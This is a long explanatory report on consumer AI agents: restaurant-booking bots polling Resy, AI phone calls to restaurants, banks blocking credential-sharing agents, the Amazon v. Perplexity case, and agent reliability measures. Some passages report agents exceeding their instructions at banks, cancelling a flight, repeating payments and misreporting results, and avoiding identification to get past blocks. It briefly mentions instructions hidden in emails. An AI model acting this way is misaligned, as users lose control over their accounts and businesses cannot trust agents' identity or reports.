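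Neither account suggests that Bahr-de Stefano's requests slowed Resy down, and a big platform could probably handle 56 a second. The larger problem is that each user gains by checking more often. Suppose ten agents are watching for the same table, each checking every 18 seconds from a random starting time. Each has a 10% chance of seeing it first. If one agent starts checking every nine seconds, its chance rises to about 20%. If the other nine do the same, everyone is back at 10%, and the platform has twice as many requests to answer.

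People without an agent do worse as more agents join. Someone who refreshes the page once a minute would see a free table before a single agent that checks every 18 seconds about 15% of the time. With ten such agents, the chance falls below 3%. The person also has to click through the booking form faster than software can.

Automated checks for restaurant tables predate language models. Fortune (2014) described TableSweep, a free site that scanned fully booked restaurants on OpenTable, another reservation platform, every five seconds and took the first table to open up. It made 720 checks an hour, more than three times the rate that got Bahr-de Stefano into trouble. But one TableSweep scan could serve a thousand people who wanted the same restaurant, while a thousand separate agents, each checking every 18 seconds, would send nearly 280 times as many requests.

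An agent's maker could pool its users' checks in the same way. Otherwise, the load grows with every user who asks for a table. Asking has also become much easier, because a diner can now type "keep trying until you get one" instead of writing a program. Cost still deters some people, and Jackson expects that such heavy use will require a premium subscription.

### Waiting lists and alerts

A waiting list makes repeated checks unnecessary. The platform records each cancellation, so it can notify everyone on the list. If one table opens in a day, a thousand polling agents send 4.8 million requests to find it, while a waiting list needs at most a thousand messages.

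Resy offers alerts through its Notify function. Columbia News Service's *New York Banned Reservation Resales* (2025) describes New Yorkers who set more of these alerts than alarms. Alerts reduce traffic, but when they go to everyone at once, users still compete to respond first. An agent with access to its user's notifications can open the link within seconds, while a person may be driving or in a meeting, so alerts don't make booking any fairer.

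The platform could instead offer the table to one person at a time and give each ten minutes to accept. Speed would then matter little, and polling would give no advantage. But if six people in a row ignore the offer, an hour is lost, which is too long when someone cancels at six o'clock for a table at seven. One person with several accounts could also hold several places in the queue.

Users can already join some restaurants' waitlists and book tables through ChatGPT's connection to Yelp, according to PYMNTS's *Yelp Lets Users Book Tables From Within ChatGPT* (2026). Once a user has a place in line, the agent doesn't need to check every few seconds whether a table is free.

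### Resy's rules on bots

Before New York passed its law on reservation sales, Resy wrote in a joint statement with the booking platform Tock that it deactivates rogue accounts, cancels suspicious reservations and blocks bot traffic. Its stated concern was people who resell tables without the restaurant's permission. Axios has since reported a broader warning from Resy, of account deletion for anyone who uses an automated agent, which would include someone whose agent is booking a single dinner for them.

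Resy does allow agents to use official connections. When it announced its ChatGPT connection, Resy wrote that it wanted people to be able to book its restaurants while deciding where to eat. Anthropic's *Resy* page offers a similar connection for Claude, with live availability. Resy's objection is therefore to software that operates its site as though it were the customer. An official connection also lets Resy decide how often an agent may send requests.

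The account holder is penalized when an agent breaks the rules. That is fair if the person chose to check every few seconds. But someone who tells an agent to keep looking may not know how often it loads the page, and the agent's maker loses nothing when Resy closes the account. A maker could prevent many suspensions by using ordinary software to limit how often the agent loads the page and showing users the limit.

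### Resale bots came first

Restaurants were complaining about bots well before consumer agents could book tables. Those bots mostly belonged to resellers, who book popular times and sell them to diners. Jonas Frey founded Appointment Trader, a marketplace for such bookings, in 2021. Its users have bid for tables at 4 Charles Prime Rib, according to Columbia News Service, so resellers also had reason to book the table that Bahr-de Stefano's tool was trying to get.

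People automate bookings because they can resell reservations at high prices. A reservation on Appointment Trader costs $80 to $100, and more than $200 at peak times in New York, according to Fox Business' *Restaurateur says 'fighting for our lives' against reservation scalping trend*. The Hustle's *In the battle for restaurant reservations, it’s diners vs. bots* reports that the site has handled more than $2.4 million in reservation sales. On a rival marketplace, someone listed a Saturday table for two at the Indian restaurant Semma for $480.

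Staff at Double Chicken Please, a bar on New York's Lower East Side, learned to recognise these bookings in 2023. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reports that the bookings began soon after an award named the bar the best in North America. Some came from accounts with email addresses of jumbled letters and numbers, and others from accounts that had booked seven o'clock every Friday and Saturday for several weekends. Some guests seemed nervous at the door because they were using a name that wasn't theirs.

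The best-documented harm from resale is empty tables. One restaurateur told Fox Business that 25% of her reservations had suddenly become no-shows, and that different people kept arriving under the same name. When resellers failed to find a buyer, the restaurants couldn't collect the no-show fee, which The Hustle attributes to invalid credit cards. A reseller who books with an invalid card loses almost nothing if the table doesn't sell. If a reseller's bot books ten tables and two sell for $100 each, the reseller keeps $140 after a 30% commission, and the restaurant may have eight empty tables.

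### What restaurants report about personal agents

People who book through a personal agent normally intend to eat the dinner, so they have much less reason to leave a table empty. Some restaurants still find these bookings unreliable. Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of Golden Steer in New York, told the food site Grub Street that AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled and the most prone to errors. *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts* (Barmann, 2026) repeats her complaint and gives the example of a table for five booked for a party of two.

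The cancellations may happen because an agent makes it easy to hold tables at three restaurants while the user decides between them. Without an agent, the user would have to fill in three forms and remember to cancel two bookings. However, Signorelli gave no figures, and it isn't clear how the restaurant identifies AI bookings. If staff notice an AI booking mainly when something is wrong with it, they will count accurate ones as human and overestimate the agents' error rate.

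Diners also suspect that agents are booking tables before people can. Barmann tried to book Julius' Castle in San Francisco at noon, when OpenTable released the tables. Every slot he tried was taken, and within about 90 seconds all reservations for a month were gone. He doubted that people alone had done this. Another diner lost a table during checkout for a one-night pizza event at a different San Francisco restaurant, and complained that everything was gone within two seconds.

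High demand can produce the same result as bots, though bots are a reasonable suspicion in both cases. If 3,000 people try to book 1,000 tables at noon, the tables can all go in 90 seconds with everyone clicking by hand. Even if software booked some of them, neither diner could tell whether resellers or people who wanted to eat there were using it. The platform could look for accounts that booked within a fraction of a second, and the restaurant could later check how many of those bookings were used by the person named on the reservation.

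| Complaint | Resale bots | Personal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Empty tables | One restaurateur reported 25% no-shows | One co-owner reported more cancellations, without figures |
| Wrong details | False names and unusable email addresses | Wrong party size |
| Uncollected fees | Invalid cards | Diners contest the fees with AI-written letters |
| Heavy page traffic | Resy reports blocking it | About 200 requests an hour from one account |
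| Tables gone at once | Suspected, but the type of bot is unknown | Suspected, but the type of bot is unknown |

New York's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act took effect on 17 February 2025. Weiss (2025) explains in *New York Curbs Scalping of Restaurant Reservations* that the Act prohibits anyone without a written agreement with the restaurant from listing or selling its reservations on a website or app, but doesn't ban all reservation sales. On that description, an agent that books a table for its own user doesn't list or sell reservations. A service that uses AI to find tables and then sells them would be much closer to what the Act prohibits. By July 2025, Appointment Trader was planning to test the law with AI, and Illinois lawmakers have since written their own rules for reservation platforms. Repeated checking for tables by personal agents is therefore mostly governed by the platforms'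 terms, apart from the wider lawsuits over agents' access to websites.

### Automated calls

Agents can also phone restaurants. Meta tested calls through Muse in September 2026, and human contractors made some of them. Kowalski (2026) reports in *UK Restaurants Push Back on AI Booking Bots After Meta's Muse Launch* that Meta's help page lists a limit of 20 Muse calls per user per day.

A server can answer a page request in a fraction of a second, but a phone call takes up an employee's time. If a user has an agent call 20 restaurants about Saturday night and each call lasts two minutes, the restaurants together spend 40 minutes on the phone, and at most one of them gets a guest. Few people would make 20 calls for one dinner because it would take too much of their time. An agent removes that limit, but restaurants still spend as much time on each call.

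Human contractors may handle a noisy dining room or an unexpected question better than software does. But they know only what the agent has told them about the guest, so they can't say whether 8:30 would work unless the user has already covered that. They also make the call harder to classify, because a contractor can truthfully deny being a bot even though an AI agent arranged the call.

On 28 November 2026, the Guardian reported that automated booking enquiries were causing trouble for British restaurants. *ШІ-боти почали зривати бронювання в ресторанах, і власники повертаються до телефонів* (Зайонц, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of that report, describes a call to Dave Strauss, co-owner of Bouchon Racine in London. The voice sounded almost human, but Strauss grew suspicious and asked whether it was a bot. It said it was, and he told it never to ring again.

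The call's description doesn't identify the product that rang him, and Kowalski stresses that nobody has confirmed it was Meta's Muse. Readers could easily assume it was, because Meta had launched Muse in Britain four days before the report. Other agents, including Instinct, also make such calls, and building one doesn't require a large company. Never Enough's *Never call a restaurant again* describes building a voice agent in about ten minutes with a tool called Lindy.

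Зайонц mentions Muse's millions of US downloads in the same passage as a wave of automated accounts on Resy, some able to refresh a page thousands of times. Muse's popularity doesn't show that it produced that traffic. However, Muse can use a business's ordinary website when it has no special connection to that business, so a platform that looks only for traffic from official partners could miss it.

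Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reports that Britain has no comprehensive industry figures on the disruption. The public record contains only a few restaurateurs' accounts from the week of a heavily publicised launch, when reporters were asking about AI calls. These accounts show that such calls happen, but not whether a restaurant should expect one a month or 20 a day.

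### Losing touch with guests

Some restaurateurs are bothered more by the loss of personal contact with diners than by the extra work. Jeremy King, who owns Simpson's in the Strand, Arlington and The Park in London, told the Guardian that his restaurants were gradually returning to a more traditional approach because communication had become so impersonal. He suggested that diners might have more luck getting the table they wanted by phoning.

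A conversation gives the restaurant information that a form may leave out. Staff can learn that the guest is celebrating a birthday, suggest a quieter table or offer a time that suits the kitchen better. They may also get a sense of whether the caller will turn up, which matters especially before Christmas, when a popular restaurant could easily have filled an empty table. An agent can relay such details if it has them. Never Enough's voice agent, for example, could mention allergies and accept other times. But if staff ask something the agent has no answer for and it guesses, it could give them false information in the guest's name.

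A concierge who books restaurant tables for wealthy clients also warned that AI bots could cause chaos. She argued that personal contact helps her get bookings and gives restaurants a better idea of what guests need. Her experience is relevant, but cheap agents compete with the service she sells.

AI has also made written messages less informative. Ashwin Deshmukh, co-owner of the Manhattan bistro Jean's, told Grub Street that he receives AI-written emails that try to win sympathy, such as a request to move a table for six because someone is dying. Staff who have received several such emails may stop believing any of them, including one from a guest with a real emergency.

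### The diner's case for an agent

Booking a popular table by hand can take a lot of planning. In *As new Illinois law looms on third party restaurant reservation platforms*, Luckoff describes a diner who set an alarm for nine in the morning, 21 days ahead, to log on to Resy and hope for a table. Someone at a desk can do that, but a nurse on a ward, a bus driver or a teacher in class can't, nor can they refresh a page all afternoon in case someone cancels.

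An agent helps such people compete with diners who have more free time. It may help even more if someone has a disability that makes booking pages slow to use, or can't easily speak on the phone. For most diners, the attraction is convenience. *I use ChatGPT to do all of my restaurant bookings*, in Tom's Guide, describes giving the job to ChatGPT's agent after many evenings spent comparing menus and reviews only to find no free tables.

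Rich diners have long been able to pay a concierge to do this work, so a cheap agent could make access more equal. But if the fastest agents come only with expensive subscriptions, richer diners could still have an advantage. In an older essay about Google's Duplex, an early system that phoned businesses for people, The Spoon predicted that efficient bots would force other people to use bots too. The ten polling agents in the example would create the same pressure.

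Restaurants can benefit too. If a party cancels at five o'clock on a quiet Tuesday, an agent that keeps checking for openings may fill a table that would otherwise have stayed empty. At a restaurant in high demand, such as 4 Charles Prime Rib, another diner would almost certainly have taken the table anyway, so the repeated checks change who gets it but bring in no extra guests.

### Ways to reduce the burden

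The most direct way to reduce polling is to limit how often each account can send requests. If a platform allowed each account one availability check a minute, a thousand agents would send about 17 requests a second instead of 56. The platform can refuse extra requests and state how long to wait, so that a well-built agent can slow down before its user loses an account. The limit also has to allow for people, who may reload a page 20 times in the two minutes around noon when tables appear. A per-account limit works poorly against resellers, who can spread their requests across many accounts.

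Official connections already operate on a large scale. OpenTable's connection to ChatGPT accounted for 190,000 seated covers (diners served) in September, its first full month, according to EconoTimes' *OpenTable’s ChatGPT Integration Accounted for 190,000 Seated Covers in September* (2026). That is more than 6,000 diners a day. The figure excludes people who cancelled or didn't show up. Publishing the cancellation and no-show rates for these bookings beside those for ordinary bookings would be a good test of Signorelli's complaint.

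A connection that only shows free tables won't stop agents from polling restaurants that are always full, because the user still gains by checking again. The connection also needs a waiting list or an alert. Connections depend on deals between companies, too. OpenTable is one of Muse's partners in Britain, but a small agent company, or a diner who has built their own agent, may have no such agreement, in which case the agent will keep using the website.

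Deposits discourage people from holding tables they may leave empty. If a restaurant charges $50 a person at booking, a reseller holding ten tables for two has $1,000 at stake, and an invalid card fails immediately instead of after the no-show. Deposits also make an agent's mistakes more expensive. If it books for five instead of two, it ties up $250 instead of $100. Diners with little money to spare may find a deposit harder to afford than the risk of a late-cancellation fee. Deposits also don't limit repeated page requests, because an agent can still check for tables for free.

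Taking bookings only by phone stops page polling and gives the restaurant the conversation King values, but it also gives people a reason to use calling agents. Never Enough describes one that its writer built because he hated phoning restaurants and many popular ones still required it. A small restaurant might then get automated calls during dinner service in place of page requests. Deaf diners and people who can't call during opening hours would need another way to book.

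Strauss got an honest answer, but he had to ask what he was talking to. If agents identified themselves at the start of a call, staff wouldn't have to ask, and could take the booking, refuse it or direct the agent to an online form. But if every restaurant hangs up on agents that identify themselves, diners will prefer agents that don't. The practice is more likely to last if restaurants offer these agents something useful, such as a separate booking line or a place on the waiting list.

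The Spoon suggested that businesses could instead require a verified human to make the booking. This would block resellers' software, but also agents acting for people who can't easily use a phone or a website. It might not block an agent that hands its calls to human contractors. The same essay quotes the technology writer Derrick Harris, who worried that low-wage workers would have to deal with bots because richer people couldn't be bothered to call. If a contractor called, the restaurant's staff wouldn't have to talk to a bot, but they would still have to answer every call.

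British regulators have so far concentrated on the companies that make agents. Business Quarter reports that the Competition and Markets Authority obtained changes to Muse's terms before the launch and expects makers to explain their products' limitations and give customers real control over how independently an agent acts. The Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, has reminded Meta of its duties towards people who don't use Muse but whose data it handles, and Meta has agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting. These measures mainly protect customers and personal data, and put no specific new duties on restaurants that receive automated enquiries. Restaurants still have to decide for themselves how many calls and page requests to accept.

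## Banks and shops that block agents

Like the reservation platform Resy, several large US banks now try to keep outside AI agents from operating their customers' accounts. In the Axios article *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported on 22 October that major banks were detecting such agents inside accounts. Customers had usually given the agents their usernames and passwords. Some agents appeared to take steps their users hadn't asked for, and some contacted the banks' call centres.

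### The evidence behind the Axios report

The article relies on unnamed sources, including bank executives and other people familiar with the matter. It doesn't give the number of accounts, identify the agents or mention any losses. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

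A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that the bank hadn't observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". People familiar with the bank's decision said the bank had begun blocking third-party agents. Both statements can be true, because a bank can block agents before one causes trouble, and "rogue" may not describe an agent that a customer gave access to.

Axios calls agents' access to bank accounts unauthorised because most banks require human customers to log in themselves, though the customer may well have agreed to the access. Mills told CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026), that in many cases customers would have given their login to an agent the bank hadn't vetted.

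The claim that some agents exceeded their instructions is more serious, but the evidence for it is weaker. A bank that sees a $300 transfer into savings can't see the chat in which the user may have asked for it. Mills also reports that many banks can't tell whether a user directed an agent's activity. Without a complaint from the customer or a record from the agent's maker, a bank would struggle to show that an agent had exceeded its instructions. Instinct's cancellation of a flight makes the claim plausible, but that case didn't involve a bank.

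Calls from agents to call centres are hard to interpret. An agent might ring because its user asked it to query a fee, or because the website had locked it out and it was trying to finish the task by phone.

### Three visitors with the same password

Software that uses a customer's own phone, internet address and login looks like the customer to the bank, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Chris Ward, who runs enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, said he had recently built working agents in about ten minutes. He doubted that Truist's systems could distinguish the agents' activity from his own.

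| What the bank sees | Customer | Customer's agent | Thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password and security code | Correct | Correct | Correct if stolen |
| Device and network | Usually familiar | Familiar if the agent runs on the customer's computer, otherwise often a data centre | Usually unfamiliar |
| Clicks and typing | Human | Often fast and regular | Human or automated |

No row in the table distinguishes between a thief, an agent and the customer. An unfamiliar network, for example, could mean a thief, a cloud agent or a customer on holiday. Meena Athinathan, who leads the banking business at the consulting firm Cognizant, criticised identity checks that banks perform only at login. Such a check can't detect when a customer logs in and then hands the session to an agent.

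Agents also make old warning signs less useful. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 logins a day from data centres, 900 of them from thieves. Blocking all of these logins is sensible because 90% come from thieves. If 9,000 customers then start using cloud agents that each log in once a day, the bank receives 10,000 such logins, and only 9% come from thieves. Blocking them all would still stop the thieves, but it would also block 9,100 legitimate logins, while allowing them all would let the thieves in.

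When a customer complains that $500 went to the wrong person, the bank may not be able to tell what happened. The customer or the agent could have picked the wrong name from a list, or a thief could have sent the money. The bank's log might contain the same correct password, new payee and transfer in all three cases.

Who pays for a disputed payment depends on whether it was made by a thief or by an agent the customer let in, because the law treats the two differently. The trade magazine Digital Transactions (2026) describes the customer and the customer's agent as different risks, almost certainly with different liability. A customer who once shared a login with an agent could therefore find it harder to prove a real theft. The agent's maker holds a record that might show whether the agent made the payment, but the bank may not know which maker to ask.

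### How each bank has responded

JPMorgan has taken one of the firmest positions. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on 13 October that the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting in them (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, 2026). He also told analysts that customers who authorise an agent must take responsibility for that decision, according to a Chinese news report, Cailianshe's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026). A spokesperson for Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, told Axios that customers shouldn't give their usernames and passwords to anyone.

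Citi doesn't let third-party agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions directly on its digital platform, Cailianshe reports. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to take part in authorising a transfer before money leaves. In October the bank emailed customers asking them not to share their logins with AI assistants. Keverenge (2026), in *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*, adds that customers who do could be responsible for the consequences, subject to consumer protection law.

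Under updated terms that took effect on 24 November, Wells Fargo may treat requests from a customer's AI tool "as if they came directly from you", according to the bank's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). Customers must manage the tool's access. The terms do not ban agents outright, but the bank reserves the right to restrict or block certain tools. Customers are also responsible for anything done by people they give access to, including through Wells Fargo's own AI tools.

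Other banks have similar terms. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), a post on a consultant's blog, lists Citi, PNC and Citizens among the banks that hold customers liable for what their agents do.

Blocking an agent can stop a mistaken transfer, whereas a term that makes the customer liable for the transfer prevents mistakes only by frightening some people out of using an agent. Such a term also gives the bank less reason to catch errors itself, and it helps the bank in a dispute over whether the customer authorised the payment.

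Regulators are examining whether these liability policies are fair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (7 December 2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that AI labs should get no exemption from liability, because making developers answer for their products was the best way to keep those products safe. The banks' terms put the responsibility on the customer instead, although the customer can't inspect or repair the agent.

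### Read-only access

Mills reports that most banks have authorised read-only access for agents or are moving towards it. Banks already give budgeting programs such as Quicken this kind of access. The broker Charles Schwab blocks unauthorised agents from logging in as customers, but plans an official connection through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI systems to outside data. Agents could use this connection to see balances and investment research, but not to transfer money.

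A limit on what an agent can do in an account is reliable only if the bank enforces it. A customer who gives an agent a password and tells it to "only look" has still given it full access, and the agent may lose that instruction, as OpenClaw may have done in Summer Yue's inbox. An older Bank of America page warns that a third party with a customer's login keeps it on file and may continue to use it after the customer stops using the service. With an official connection, customers don't share a password, and they can see a list of connected companies and remove any of them.

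| Error | Does read-only access to the bank account prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The agent transfers money to the wrong person, or twice | Yes |
| The agent pays for a hotel room twice with a stored card | No, because the hotel's website takes the payment |
| The agent reports a false balance | No, though a direct data feed avoids misread screens |
| The agent reveals account details to someone else | No |
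| A bill goes unpaid because the user thought the agent had paid it | No, and the restriction can cause this error |

Read-only bank access would not have stopped most of the purchases in the documented cases. A shop collects the money through the card company, so an agent can spend it without opening the bank's website. Operator ordered eggs through Instacart, and Muse booked the Marriott through a payment process that didn't require it to operate a bank account. Read-only access protects mainly against bad transfers, which matters because a bank transfer may be much harder for a customer to recover than a card payment.

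The restriction also stops agents from making payments, which some people want them to do. An agent can see an electricity bill and a balance large enough to cover it, but can't pay the bill. If the user then gives the agent their full login, the safer connection does little to protect the account.

The trading app Robinhood limits losses by giving agents accounts separate from the customer's other funds, with hard spending limits and a button that shuts the agent off. Robinhood still makes customers bear any losses. Athinathan praised the controls, but said that regulators hadn't agreed on who is responsible when an agent fails.

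### Amazon's lawsuit over Comet

In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. A shopper who has logged in to Amazon can ask the Assistant to find and buy something. The case is the main legal test of whether a site can refuse an agent that its customer has chosen to use.

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), a company bringing a civil claim under the Act must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or went beyond the access it had, and obtained information as a result. The company must also prove that it lost at least $5,000 within a year.

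Amazon complained that Perplexity didn't disclose when its agent was shopping for a person and that the agent sent sensitive data to Perplexity's servers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* reports that Amazon had also told Perplexity the agent worsened customers' experience and reduced advertising revenue.

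An earlier case appeared to favour Amazon. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could withdraw a third party's access even though users had shared their passwords. According to Mondaq, a company that kept accessing the platform after receiving a letter telling it to stop was breaking the law.

Perplexity answered that the shopper, not the company, was accessing Amazon. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card details at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does far more than a browser that displays pages, and that Perplexity itself had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper. Perplexity also accused Amazon of trying to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

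A district court sided with Amazon in March 2026. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* (2026) reports that the court found strong evidence that Perplexity had accessed password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation, and ordered the company to keep the Assistant out while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit suspended that order during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August.

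The appeal depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the shopper's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser does. The Assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The judges reasoned that only a person can access a computer and that the Assistant is a tool, so the shopper is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. In their view, Perplexity did not access them by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

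The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called this conclusion legally and technically right. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, describing the Assistant as "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The case is back in the district court, where Amazon can still pursue its claims but no longer has an order keeping the Assistant out.

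The court ruled on who is accessing the site, but it didn't require any site to let an agent in. Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service, and shoppers who break them risk losing their accounts. The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm alert, stresses that the court was answering a new question on the facts before it. Appeals courts elsewhere in the country can reach a different answer.

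The ruling, as Rijo describes it, covers agents that run on a shopper's own machine. Some agents, such as Muse and Instinct, can browse from computers in the cloud, and the ruling leaves open how courts will treat them. A bank that told the maker of a cloud agent to stay out might have a stronger case than Amazon had against Perplexity.

A bank could also use the decision against its customers. If the agent is a tool and the shopper is the one acting, the bank could argue, as Wells Fargo does, that an agent's request counts as the customer's own. The court was interpreting a hacking law, though, not deciding who pays for a mistaken transfer.

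### Customers' safety and companies' interests

The banks have good reasons to refuse agents that log in with a customer's password. The agent's maker may store the password, the bank can't limit what the agent does with it, and both tests and incidents show that agents repeat payments and misreport results. A bank also has to act before it knows how common these problems are, because customers would lose money while it waited for a reliable count.

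Banks would also lose income if agents worked well. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned in September that AI assistants could keep comparing interest rates and move customers' money to wherever it earned most. US checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, according to Cailianshe, while some online banks and investment platforms pay 3.3% to 5%. Banks fund loans with these cheap deposits. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* argues that banks' profits on deposits and credit cards depend heavily on customers not bothering to switch.

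Charles Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, dismissed Sløk's warning as greatly exaggerated, because better rates have long been available and customers can already move their money online quickly. That is a fair point about customers who care enough to look, but Sløk's concern is about the rest, who leave their money where it is because moving it is a chore that an agent would do for them.

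Several companies that restrict outside agents are promoting their own. Schwab has an assistant called Charley, and Colliander (2026) reports in the Swedish news article *Bankerna* that large US banks have tightened their terms while building AI assistants. A bank can supervise its own assistant more easily, but it has little reason to let that assistant recommend a competitor's savings account. Amazon's complaint about advertising points to a similar conflict, because an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product may skip the adverts Amazon sells.

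The banks' security concerns may be sincere even if they also have a commercial motive for blocking agents. Public statements don't show which motive matters more, but how a bank treats safer alternatives is better evidence. Schwab's planned connection would let an outside agent see a customer's balance and point out a better rate elsewhere, while the customer would make the transfer. This would take the customer a few minutes and remove the risk of the agent making a mistake in the transfer. A bank that refused even this would find it harder to justify the refusal on security grounds.

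Blocking can also make agents harder to detect. A bank can fairly easily block traffic from data centres, which stops cloud agents. Their users can then switch to an agent that runs in the browser on their own laptop and shares their IP address and logged-in session. The bank would then detect fewer agents and know less about how many remained. There are no public figures on how many users have switched, but any rule that blocks only recognisable agents creates an incentive to avoid being recognised. Perplexity faced the same incentive at Amazon, since an agent that identifies itself to a site that forbids agents is easier to block.

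According to Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?*, some retailers, including Starbucks, Lowe's and Wyndham Hotels, have built a presence inside ChatGPT. They gain customers who prefer to shop that way, and they decide what the agent can do there.

### Agent credentials that a site can verify

A site could make finer distinctions if agents proved their identity. In one common design, the agent's maker keeps a secret digital key and publishes a matching one. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key, and the site uses the published key to confirm that the request came from that maker and that nobody altered it on the way. A thief can copy the agent's name into a request but can't produce the signature without the secret key.

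DWT's *The Next AI Frontier*, a briefing by a law firm, compares three early systems:

- Web Bot Auth, from the internet company Cloudflare, shows a site that its traffic comes from a known source of automation.
- Visa's framework gives agents credentials that banks can check while they decide whether to approve a card payment.
- Mastercard's tokens link a particular agent to a particular customer's account and to the purchases that customer has allowed.

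In March 2026 an agent chose a shop and bought a book with a Visa credential, without the customer entering anything. Banco Santander called it Europe's first live payment carried out by an agent from start to finish, according to *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it* (2026), a blog post by Callsign, which sells fraud detection.

Athinathan wants banks to confirm that they have the right human and the right agent, that the agent has permission, and that the customer meant it to do what it did. A signature from the agent's maker could confirm only that it is the right agent. The bank could confirm the customer's identity through its own app and check permission against a list of what the customer has allowed. The customer's intention is the hardest to establish, and for a large or unusual payment the bank may still have to ask.

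Such checks would let a bank give agents partial access. It could let a recognised agent read balances and pay the customer's usual electricity company up to $200, but ask the customer to approve any payment to a new recipient in the bank's app. Ward pointed out that companies' treasury departments already work this way, giving software limited authority to move money and logging what it does. A similar log at the bank would also help with the disputed $500 transfer by showing which agent sent the money and under which permission.

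Signed requests would also improve fraud detection. If the 9,000 customers' agents in the earlier example all signed their requests, the bank could exclude them, and thieves would again account for 900 of the remaining 1,000 data-centre logins. An agent running unsigned in a customer's own browser would still look like the customer, so the benefit depends on most makers signing their agents' requests.

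Agent developers will take part in signing only if it gets their agents in. If Comet had identified itself on every visit, Amazon could have used the label to block it. Shops also have a reason to cooperate, because they risk losing the money in a chargeback if they have no proof that the customer authorised an agent's purchase. DWT expects shops without such proof to keep using fraud controls that block agents.

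Whoever decides which agents count as trusted will also have considerable power over the market. If Visa, Mastercard or a large bank accepted agents from only a few big makers, good agents built by small companies or by customers themselves would stay locked out. Published requirements and a way to appeal refusals would reduce that risk. A draft US bill would go further by requiring platforms with at least 50 million users to open their interfaces to third-party agents, according to the software company OvationCXM.

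An agent with a valid credential can still misread a date, pay twice or follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email. But the credential would let the bank identify whose agent had made the mistake, and block only that agent if it kept making mistakes.

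## What repeated tests show about agents' reliability

When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it showed reporters a video of someone directing a computer by voice. Fortune (2026) described the interaction as seamless, though staged. A successful demonstration shows that an agent can do a task, but it gives little idea of how often the agent fails. Viewers don't know how many attempts came before the recorded one. Even in a single live attempt, an agent that fails half the time has a 50% chance of succeeding.

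A string of successes is better evidence of reliability than a single success, but it must be long to show that an agent rarely fails. An agent with a 5% success rate would pass a single test only one time in twenty, so one success is good evidence that the true rate is above 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at least 98% takes 149 successes in a row.

### Average success, pass@k and pass^k

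Average success is the share of all runs that succeed. Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts at the same task, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all k.

Suppose an agent manages to book a restaurant table half the time. In four independent attempts, it has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.5⁴) of succeeding at least once and about a 6% chance (0.5⁴) of succeeding every time.

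| Measure | Opening hours | Table booking | Both tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| pass@4 | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| pass^4 | 100% | 6% | 53% |

A developer could therefore report the same agent's score as 97%, 75% or 53%. Pass@k suits tasks where failed attempts do no harm and someone can pick out the good result, such as searching several times for a cheap flight. Pass^k is the better guide for payments and bookings, because a failed attempt can leave an unwanted charge or reservation.

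If runs are independent, pass^k lies between the average success rate raised to the power k and the average itself. An agent with 75% average success would have a pass^4 of 32% if it had a 75% chance on every task, but 75% if it always solved three-quarters of the tasks and never solved the rest.

Testers have to estimate pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of a task, from a limited number of runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula C(c, k) / C(n, k) for each task, where n is the number of runs, c is the number of successes and C counts the ways to choose k runs. It then averages the results over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in seven of ten runs, 21 of the 45 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 47%.

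Small error rates add up across separate tasks, as they do across the steps of one booking. An agent that completes each task 98% of the time will complete ten in a row only about 82% of the time, if its failures are independent. Someone who gives it ten tasks a week should expect about ten failures a year. If the failures cluster on one difficult website, the user will have more weeks without a problem, but the expected yearly total is the same.

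### The same tasks, run ten times

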